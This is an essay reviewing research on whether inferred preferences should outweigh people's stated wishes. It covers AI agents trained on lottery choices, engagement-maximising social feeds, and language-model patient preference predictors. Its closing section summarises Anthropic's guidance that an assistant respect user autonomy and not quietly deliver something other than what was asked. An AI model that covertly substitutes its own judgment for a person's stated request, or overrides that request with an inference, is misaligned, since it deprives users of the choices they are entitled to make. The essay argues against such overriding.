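Ellis and Huang also had Claude write instructions for each person, based on that person's 13 choices. An agent that followed these instructions matched 73% of later decisions, about as many as the agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's own, and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. So words can convey roughly as much as 13 choices, but people's own instructions left out much of this information. Instructions that a model infers from someone's choices are inferred preferences written as statements,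 so the person can read them and say where they are wrong, which they can't do with a list of choices.

The averages hide large differences between people. The agent that had their choices did better for 46% of people, the agent that had their instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were also poor at judging which agent suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better agent when they had to choose one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most people picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations.

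The two agents disagreed about a quarter of the time. When the researchers gave a single model both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of its conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference. If a user supplies both, the model she uses may partly determine whether her choices or her instructions prevail.

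### What the match rate measures

Testing an agent against people's later choices makes sense if it is supposed to choose as its owner would, but the test favours an agent that was given earlier choices. People made both sets of choices, between similar lotteries, in one session that took 27 minutes on average, so any habit that influenced the first set probably influenced the second. If the researchers had asked people to price the new lotteries instead, the agent given choices might have lost its lead, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often chose one bet and put a higher price on the other.

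Six of the 13 problems in each set tested for Allais-type inconsistencies. For example, one problem offered a certain prize or an 80% chance of a larger one. Another offered a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. The second problem divided both chances by four, so according to expected utility theory, anyone who takes the certain prize in the first should take the 25% chance in the second, but many people take the 20% chance instead.

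Suppose a man writes, "Always pick the lottery that pays more on average." In the 13 new problems, he follows this rule nine times and breaks it four times because a nearly certain prize tempts him. An agent given his instructions follows the rule every time. An agent given his past choices has learned some of his preference for nearly certain prizes, so it breaks the rule in two of the four problems where he did and follows it in the rest.

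| Agent | Agrees with his later choices | Agrees with his rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has his instructions | 9 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Has his choices | 11 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

If his departures from his rule show what he really wants, the second agent understands him better. But if he would call them mistakes on seeing them, the first agent understands him better, and its match rate is lower because it doesn't repeat those mistakes. The last column can't show that the rule was right either, because an agent that follows the rule will always agree with it.

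Choices had the greatest advantage among people who made Allais-type choices. For people who showed no such inconsistency in the first set, Ellis and Huang found no significant difference between the agents. Each inconsistency, up to four, was associated with a fall in the match rate of 4.1 points for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with these inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. The match rates also fit another explanation, that these people have ordinary preferences but make more mistakes, which only the agent with the choices copies.

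But the critic's explanation can't account for the whole gap. In the easy problems, one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average. The agent with the choices matched 99% of people's decisions on these problems, compared with 95% for the agent with the instructions. Hardly anyone would want an agent to pick the plainly worse lottery, so these misses were probably failures of wording or interpretation. Ellis and Huang say the comparison would be harder to judge where impatience or a wish to make a good impression causes people's words and choices to differ, because people's true preferences may be unclear in those cases.

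### How a longer visit can be worth less

In the lottery experiment, people saw the average payment, the risk, and the best and worst outcomes before they chose, but someone scrolling through a feed sees the next post before she has decided whether she wants another. Kleinberg and colleagues analysed how this affects a platform that tries to please its users by maximising the time they spend on it.

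In their model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, but her impulsive side can keep her there. Four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective side wants another.
- p is the chance that an item makes her impulsive side carry on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

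Her visit has two phases. Her reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Her impulsive side then keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to her reflective side and cost it W each. Adding the phases together gives:

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1, and the platform can change p and q by changing what it shows her.

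| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as she will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

She views eight items in both the second and third feeds, but the second is worth four times as much to her. If a platform kept making the feed more tempting, it would see her viewing rise steadily until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only temptation, the feed that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

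Her benefit can rise with temptation if more tempting items are also more valuable. If v is 2 + p, her benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p increases to 0.55, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9.

Even when nothing tempts her, how long she watches can be a misleading guide to what she wants. Suppose she wants to know how to connect her earphones to her phone. One good video worth 4 gives her a net benefit of 3. Four poor ones worth an average of 1.5 each keep her watching four times as long and give her a net benefit of only 2. In an earlier version of their paper, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the feed she watches most is worse for her than the best one, it must either be more tempting or hold her interest longer with less valuable items. They also show that maximising viewing does little harm if no item is very tempting and all items are about equally valuable.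 Whether her behaviour is a good guide therefore depends on what the platform offers, which we can't tell from the behaviour alone.

The model explains how longer visits could be worth less, but not how often they are. It also assumes that the user predicts her own weakness accurately, and it counts only the benefit to her reflective side. If we accept those assumptions, her decision whether to open the app is better evidence of what she wants than how long she stays, because her reflective side makes that decision, while her impulsive side may be responsible for the last 20 minutes.

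### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. At the time, the algorithm ranked tweets mainly by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a baseline. They needed one because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets whatever the algorithm does.

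Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, what emotions its author was expressing and how the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also said how it affected their opinion of each political side. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets typically vary.

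| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the newest ones. Judged by time spent, the algorithm was giving people what they wanted. But people said they only slightly preferred its choices overall, and on politics they preferred the newest tweets. So their behaviour was a poor guide to what they wanted mainly on politics, where the tweets the algorithm picked were also much angrier.

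Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This timeline unsurprisingly satisfied people's stated preferences, since it was built from them. The more informative result is that its tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, and made readers happier.

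But the hostility fell almost entirely because people had rejected tweets from the other political side, including attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Following people's words might therefore give them a calmer feed that seldom challenges their opinions. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced attacks on the other side without increasing people's exposure to their own side. That improvement, though, came from the researchers' idea of a good feed, not from anything users had said about particular tweets.

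There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them because they were likely to provoke a response. People might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if more had been available. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study captured each timeline only at a single moment, so it can't show what would happen if a platform ranked posts this way for a year.

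### A reply is not a request for more

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of actions on the same platform, now called X, in September and October 2024. The researchers asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and security. A language model then labelled the values that posts expressed, and the researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with those in the posts they followed, saw and responded to. In the table, 1 means that two rankings were in the same order, 0 that they were unrelated and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

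| What the researchers compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Most of these choices agreed with people's words, as people followed accounts and liked and reposted posts that expressed values they said they held. Yet among posts from the accounts they followed, the algorithm tended to promote those expressing values they cared about less. A second study found a similar gap between the parties, with figures of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

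Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of liking a friend's post and no chance of replying to it. If only likes and replies count, the post scores 0.20. She has a 2% chance of liking a politician's post and a 1% chance of replying to say that he is wrong. His post scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29, so it appears above her friend's. If she replies, the algorithm may treat that as a sign that she wants to see more of his posts.

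The evidence for this loop is suggestive but limited. Replies made up 6.8% of people's interactions. If the same share applies to the 961 interactions that the researchers could label, only about 65 were replies. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation still needs an experimental test. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the finding when it reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, people's likes and reposts generally fitted their values, and only their replies did not.

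X also appears to have changed its method. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies. He said that X had since given predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, a user who behaved exactly as before would have got a very different feed because the company had changed how it interpreted her behaviour.

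Writing a reply takes longer than tapping a heart, so acting without thinking isn't the whole problem. The woman may have thought hard about what to say to the politician, but the algorithm would still be wrong to assume that she wants more posts to argue with. Some people do enjoy arguing, but her reply alone doesn't show whether she is one of them.

People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. A woman who values tolerance may want to know when her senator says something intolerant. Epstein and colleagues asked people what they valued in life, whereas Milli and colleagues asked what they wanted to see on Twitter, which is closer to what a feed's designers need to know.

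In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people say what they wanted their feeds to express, using a slider for each of the 19 values, and reordered their feeds to match. On average, the new order and the platform's ranked a pair of posts the same way only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. But a feed in alphabetical order would probably have differed just as much from the platform's, so the low agreement doesn't show which order people would prefer. People also had some trouble recognising the results of their own settings. They identified the reordered feed 73% of the time when they had set one slider and 62% when they had set several.

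### Snap decisions

If people choose differently when they act automatically, an algorithm that learns from their quick choices may learn preferences they would disown. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this with film recommendations in *Automating Automaticity*. They randomly attached invented names to real reviews, so the same film could appear to be recommended by someone of the participant's own race and gender or by someone else. Half the participants then had five minutes to pick four films, with a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a much less stressful clock.

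In the first experiment, with 981 people, participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to be like them. Among participants with plenty of time, the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers had assigned the recommenders' names at random, so the names carried no information about the films. Most people would presumably not want an algorithm to learn this habit from them and apply it to everything they watch.

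A second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't show the same pattern. The differences were 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 for the others, and neither was statistically significant. Algorithms trained on the hurried choices still favoured recommenders from the participant's own group by 3.3 places in the ranking, compared with 1.9 for algorithms trained on the unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can pick up and enlarge a tendency too small to detect in the choices themselves. That is possible, but this experiment is weaker evidence about haste than the first, because the choices that trained the algorithms showed no clear effect of haste.

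They then looked at two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people say they choose more carefully. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher, even when users said they wanted to see the posts equally. Among the quarter of posts that users least wanted to see, those by friends of their own race ranked nearly as high as posts by friends of other races in the next quarter up. The researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions. They got similar results in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims.

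This fits the idea that algorithms learn more bias from more automatic behaviour, but the two systems differ in many other ways. For example, Facebook has to guess which posts will interest someone today, but it can suggest friends largely by looking at whom they already know. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic behaviour. They also say they call careful choices "preferences" only for convenience.

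Choosing more carefully doesn't always make people kinder to other groups. On Facebook, ranking posts by what users said they wanted would have shown them more posts from other racial groups, but on Twitter it showed them fewer from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, slowing people down would not remove it, and an algorithm that learned it would have learned a preference they endorse.

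### Answers that make people look good

The difference between Facebook and Twitter may also be due to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. People may be embarrassed to say that they don't want posts from friends of another race, but not that they don't want posts from the other political party. This bias could make people's words a worse guide to their preferences than their quickest clicks.

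Agan and colleagues considered this objection. They didn't tell participants that the study was about race, and when they later asked 50 people what its purpose was, none guessed. That is reassuring, although people can give respectable answers out of habit, without suspecting a test. They also argued that a wish to look good should have affected the results for friend suggestions too. This is less convincing, because they asked how much people wanted to see each post but only how familiar each suggested friend was, and people have little to gain by lying about familiarity.

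Economists have met the same problem when they ask people what they would pay for goods that seem virtuous to buy. In *An Inferred Valuation Method*, Lusk and Norwood (2009) instead asked people what somebody else would pay. These answers were lower than what people said they would pay themselves, and closer to what people paid in an experiment with real money. For example, a woman may say she would pay an extra £2 for free-range eggs but expect her neighbour to pay only 50p extra. Her guess about her neighbour could be better evidence of what she will pay herself.

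But asking about someone else doesn't always bring words closer to behaviour. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers asked them to build a feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose sources that were more reliable than those in a feed designed to maximise engagement, and found the result more satisfying. They also included posts that the person would find entertaining or relevant.

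Since they were choosing for somebody else, they weren't simply praising their own taste. But in the egg task people predicted what a neighbour would pay, whereas designing a neighbour's feed means giving advice, and most of us recommend better choices than we make ourselves. The study also can't show how common the conflict between words and behaviour is, because Kim and colleagues left out the four volunteers who had no such conflict.

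People's wish to look good is a reason to trust their choices over their words, while haste is a reason to trust their words over their choices. If a man says he wants serious news but clicks on gossip, he may be exaggerating his interest in news, or he may be clicking without thinking. A researcher could give him more time to choose in private. If he still picked gossip, that would suggest he had exaggerated, and if he switched to news, that would suggest his earlier clicks were hasty.

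### Which system served the reader better?

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on two kinds of inferred preference. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of a set of news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both preferences from a new person's reactions to 42 posts. They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing either the one the person was predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or one at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than the random ones on every measure.

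In 2,504 cases the two models would have recommended different articles. For example, the "actual" model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, while the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend one with personal finance tips. All participants read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. They answered most of the questions on a seven-point scale.

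| Measure | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

By clicks and enjoyment, the first model understood people better. By whether they felt better off and would come back, the second did.

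The lottery experiment and the Twitter audit disagree for much the same reason. Ellis and Huang judged their agents by people's later choices, which favored the agent with the choices. Milli and colleagues judged Twitter's algorithm by what people said, and if they had used time on the platform instead, the algorithm would have come out ahead. If Ellis and Huang had shown people the cases where the agents disagreed and asked which picks they would stand by, the instructions might have done better, at least among people who regretted their Allais-type choices.

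The behaviour also differed. People chose between lotteries one pair at a time, with the odds in front of them and money at stake, whereas a tired person flicking through posts gives each one a moment's attention and has nothing in particular to gain by choosing well. It is reasonable to trust the lottery choices more, even by a standard unrelated to prediction. That would not settle what to do when a careful choice contradicts a careful statement, as the Allais-type choices may.

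The case for the "ideal" recommendations also has a weakness, since it rests mostly on what people said after reading. Someone who has just read about pensions may feel she ought to say it did her good. Khambatta and colleagues found that people were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service that made these recommendations, but nobody had to pay. A better test would be to ask readers of the finance article a month later whether they had used any of the tips.

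## Should an accurate inference override what a person says?

If a news service misjudges what someone wants to read, she loses a few minutes, but if doctors misjudge what an unconscious patient wants, they may let her die when she would have chosen to live, or keep her alive against her will. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want to be kept alive.

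In such cases, the law and medical ethics in many countries call for substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. More data about S might help answer the factual question, but it can't show that the moral claim is true. Such cases are common; Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when an important decision comes up.

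### How well relatives guess

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of 2,595 patients, each paired with a surrogate, the relative or friend who would decide for them if they couldn't. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patients' wishes beforehand didn't help. Several studies found that doctors did worse.

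Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that ignores the individual patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. In the scenarios where the comparison was possible, which were easier than most, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

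Two ways of predicting patients' wishes can be equally accurate but make very different mistakes. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 75 would refuse life support in a permanent coma and 25 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal would be right about 75 patients, but it would let the other 25 die against their wishes. Surrogates who correctly identified 57 of the 75 and 18 of the 25 would also be right about 75 patients. They would let 7 people die who wanted to live and keep 18 alive who didn't. Many people would prefer the surrogates' mistakes, because a family can usually stop treatment later but can't undo a death.

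All these figures measure how well someone predicts what patients *said* about hypothetical cases. Nobody can ask S what she wants now. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that if she recovered, her illness might have changed her answer. So studies of this kind can't show that an inference is more correct than a patient's statement, because they treat the statement as the right answer. If a patient's hypothetical answer were mistaken and a predictor worked out what he would really want, its prediction would be scored as wrong.

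### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues propose a "personalised patient preference predictor" to help families like S's. Engineers would further train, or fine-tune, a large language model on material by or about one patient, which could include emails, health records, social media posts and ideally answers to questions about treatment. Relatives and doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want, how strongly and how certainly. An earlier proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler relied on facts such as age, sex and religion. A personalised model might predict that S, unlike most young women, would want to stay on the feeding tube.

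Evidence that this would work is still thin. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues cite a prototype by Starke and colleagues, built with a different kind of machine learning, which was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as a relative. They also cite a study in which language models predicted 1,052 people's survey answers from interviews with them. The models scored about 85%, and Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

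But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that does 85% as well matches 68% of them (0.85 × 80%), the same figure as for the surrogates. The model and the surrogates also answered different questions, so the study doesn't show which would do better at a bedside.

A model may also score well without capturing much that is specific to the individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) re-examined language models that researchers had built from people's records to answer surveys in their place. The models reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers on a retest, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%. S's family can already guess what most women of 26 would want. They need to know whether she was different,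 and a model's overall accuracy is weak evidence that it can detect this.

The proposal's aim also makes the predictor's accuracy difficult to test. Earp and colleagues say the predictor should identify treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. In their example, a patient refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, and they don't think this is a reason to withhold intravenous drugs once she is unconscious. That seems humane, but if she had also refused the drugs in a hypothetical scenario, the usual test would count the predictor as wrong for recommending them. To count it as right, researchers would have to decide that her fear wasn't part of what she really wanted, which is a normative assumption.

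### A prediction is not a decision

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of what someone wants might not give anyone the right to act on it. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that giving a patient the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting their autonomy. He still thinks predictors could be worthwhile, because using them might honour a patient's identity and spare relatives some distress.

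He argues that if acting on a patient's presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, a doctor could secretly give her a placebo, even when she can speak for herself, whenever the doctor had good reason to think she would approve. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that a competent patient's current choice takes priority, however well the deception fits her values. Inference becomes relevant only when she can't choose. They argue that following the values she used to hold then respects her more than relying on someone else's view of her best interests.

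The reply is convincing for S, because nobody can ask for her consent and somebody has to decide. But on this view, the predictor has a role because S cannot speak, and a more accurate predictor would have no more right to overrule a patient who can speak.

Annoni's point also helps explain why a written directive differs from a very good prediction. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence. A will works the same way. If a man's will leaves his house to his sister, letters showing that he had come to prefer his nephew don't give the nephew the house, because he never changed the will. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a patient's stated wishes above her presumed ones, and her presumed wishes above a judgment of her best interests.

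Other critics object that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband reports that his wife recently told him she wouldn't want a ventilator, doctors will take him seriously even if he never understood why. This is a good answer to the objection, but the husband is passing on something his wife said, while the predictor would often be inferring something she never said. The comparison therefore gives more support to a machine that finds her past statements than to one that extrapolates from them.

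Some patients also care how others reach the decision. S might have hated the idea of a company's software reading her messages, even if it got the right answer. Earp and colleagues would deal with this by asking people in advance whether they want a predictor and which data it may use. Many people apparently would want one. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using one if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% were opposed. If a patient agrees beforehand, there is a reason to follow the prediction beyond its accuracy, because doing so carries out her own decision.

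How much authority a prediction should have is still an open question. Rid and Wendler suggested that it could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that any surrogate may reject, or a strong default that doctors follow unless there is compelling evidence against it. A predictor could play any of these roles with the same accuracy. In practice, an aid to discussion might turn into a strong default. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) raises the worry that exhausted relatives may find it hard to resist a tool that offers a direct, numerical answer.

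### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails no matter what the patient left behind. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice messaged a friend a month ago that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine, her family should read that message. A fine-tuned model would only repeat its content, without the date, the tone or any sign that she was talking to someone she trusted.

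Even if Alice never mentioned anything relevant, the model would produce an answer. It might draw on a pattern from its general training, such as a link between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. The answer would then be based on what other people want, even if it sounded exactly like Alice.

Marchegiani thinks that in the most realistic case, the evidence conflicts. Alice might have spent years in a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and repeated its teaching to her family. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept up the old view at home for fear of being judged. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce what appears most often in its training data, so her many old statements would probably outweigh her few recent ones.

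Marchegiani would instead use AI to search Alice's messages and show her family the relevant ones, for and against, with dates and sources. This makes the evidence easier to check but intrudes more on her privacy, since her family might learn about an affair while looking for her views on ventilators.

Her dilemma leaves out cases in which no single message shows what the person would want, but many small clues suggest the same answer. Alice may never have discussed life support, but she may have turned down two operations, complained bitterly about a week in hospital and written often about how much her independence mattered to her. A doctor infers a disease from symptoms that prove nothing individually, and a model might similarly learn something from Alice's clues that her family would miss if they saw them in a list. Earp and colleagues have this in mind when they say that a predictor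 could infer the underlying structure of someone's preferences. A fair test of whether current models can do this would compare their answers with those of relatives who had seen the same messages.

Earp and colleagues' 2026 defence appeared before Marchegiani's article but addresses some of her concerns. They say that engineers can adjust how strongly a model relies on the patient's data instead of its general training. They also suggest that the model could give reasons, such as citing an email in which a man wrote that he was sad that the recipient's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, and that he would never want to be kept alive like that himself. A family could check that email, if it exists. Marchegiani notes that engineers currently have no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular message, so the model's stated reason might not be what produced the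 answer. Combining the predictor with her search tool would at least let relatives look up the message.

Both sides agree that a clear, recent directive would be better than either tool. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put more effort into helping people write one. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such campaigns have had little success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes people more likely to get the care they wanted. If we can't infer what Alice would choose from impersonal data, we might still be able to infer what would be good for her. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors for decisions about best interests, where no one claims to speak for the patient.

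### When the person can answer back

A doctor treating the frightened patient while she is awake might be certain that she wants to live, that the drug would save her and that only fear is making her refuse it. He can offer a numbing cream, a sedative or another conversation. But if she understands the consequences and still says no, he must not inject her, even though his inference is just as good as it would be if she were unconscious.

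Part of the reason is that people usually have the best evidence about what they want. But this doesn't make every statement more reliable than every inference. Take a waiter who knows that a regular customer orders fish 99 times out of 100. Tonight she asks for chicken. If customers name the wrong dish 2% of the time, the probability that she wants chicken is

0.01 × 0.98 ÷ (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 33%

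The waiter would be right to suspect a slip. He should still ask, because if she says "chicken" again, and a second slip is as unlikely as the first, the probability that she wants chicken rises to 96%.

Her second answer is also an order for chicken, which the calculation leaves out. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that a person who says what she intends is often making a decision rather than reporting one she has already made. An observer can predict her decision but can't make it for her. The same is true of consent, promises and votes. A pollster who is nearly certain how a woman will vote has no right to fill in her ballot, and if she votes differently than he expected, he can't dismiss her vote as an error.

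This defence works best for statements that are decisions. It gives people no special authority over facts, such as which wine they will enjoy or why they chose it, and psychologists have found that people often get such facts wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that young academics expected to be much happier for years if they got tenure than if they didn't. Academics whose tenure had already been decided were about equally happy whether or not they had got it.

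People's mistakes about how they will feel matter when a request depends on them. If a patient refuses dialysis because she is sure she would be miserable, and most people on dialysis turn out to be happier than she imagines, her doctor should tell her so. She may change her mind. If she doesn't, other patients' experience doesn't prove her wrong, because she may differ from them or care about something besides happiness. Observers also make mistakes. Surrogates are wrong about a third of the time, and a model that learned from her words would learn her mistaken forecasts too.

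The evidence against self-knowledge mostly supports giving people information and asking again. It would justify overruling them only if people who are probably wrong about their own good lose the right to decide. Even Thaler and Sunstein, who think people often choose badly, want cafeteria customers to be free to take the cake. People may also misjudge whom to trust with a decision, as they did when choosing between AI agents in the lottery experiment, but we don't usually take away someone's right to choose a lawyer because they choose badly.

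### Margo's two wishes

Sometimes a person has said two incompatible things, the second after illness has changed how they think. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had met. She painted the same simple picture again and again, enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and read mysteries, although she seemed to lose her place from day to day. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now caught pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

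Dworkin argued that respecting Margo's autonomy means following the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. A woman who has prized her independence and intellect may reasonably think that years of dementia would spoil the life she has made, however pleasant they felt. Margo can no longer form such a judgment, so Dworkin thought her earlier one still stands. He allowed that doctors might have other good reasons to treat her, but said they could not appeal to her autonomy.

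The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in a 1995 reply. She pointed out that people who sign such documents usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that Margo can't revise hers after experiencing it. Many people also take each day as it comes rather than thinking of their lives as stories that need the right ending, and they may sign a form without much thought. Dresser asked why a woman who is enjoying her life should die for the sake of values she no longer has or remembers.

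Dworkin's argument is more convincing if Margo's refusal was well informed and reflected how she had always lived, while Dresser's is more convincing if she signed a form with little thought. The conflict remains either way, because Margo now still has an interest in living to enjoy things like her sandwiches. Continuing treatment leaves more time to correct a mistake, although if Dworkin is right, each extra year makes the mistake worse.

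A predictor wouldn't help much. A model trained on the letters Margo wrote at 40 would probably recommend against antibiotics, while one trained on her smiles and requests at 54 would recommend giving them. Both models could be perfectly accurate, and her doctors would still have to decide whether her earlier or current wishes should have authority. Earp and colleagues want to infer what a patient valued when she was last competent, but they add that her current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

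### What AI companies tell their models

Most users of AI assistants can object if the assistant misjudges what they want. Under the constitution that Askell and Carlsmith wrote for Anthropic's Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want a different argument. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it doesn't have to fix them. If the programmer insists on a method that seems poor, Claude can object but should then use that method. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting the user's autonomy. If Claude won't do something, it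 should say so and not quietly deliver something else.

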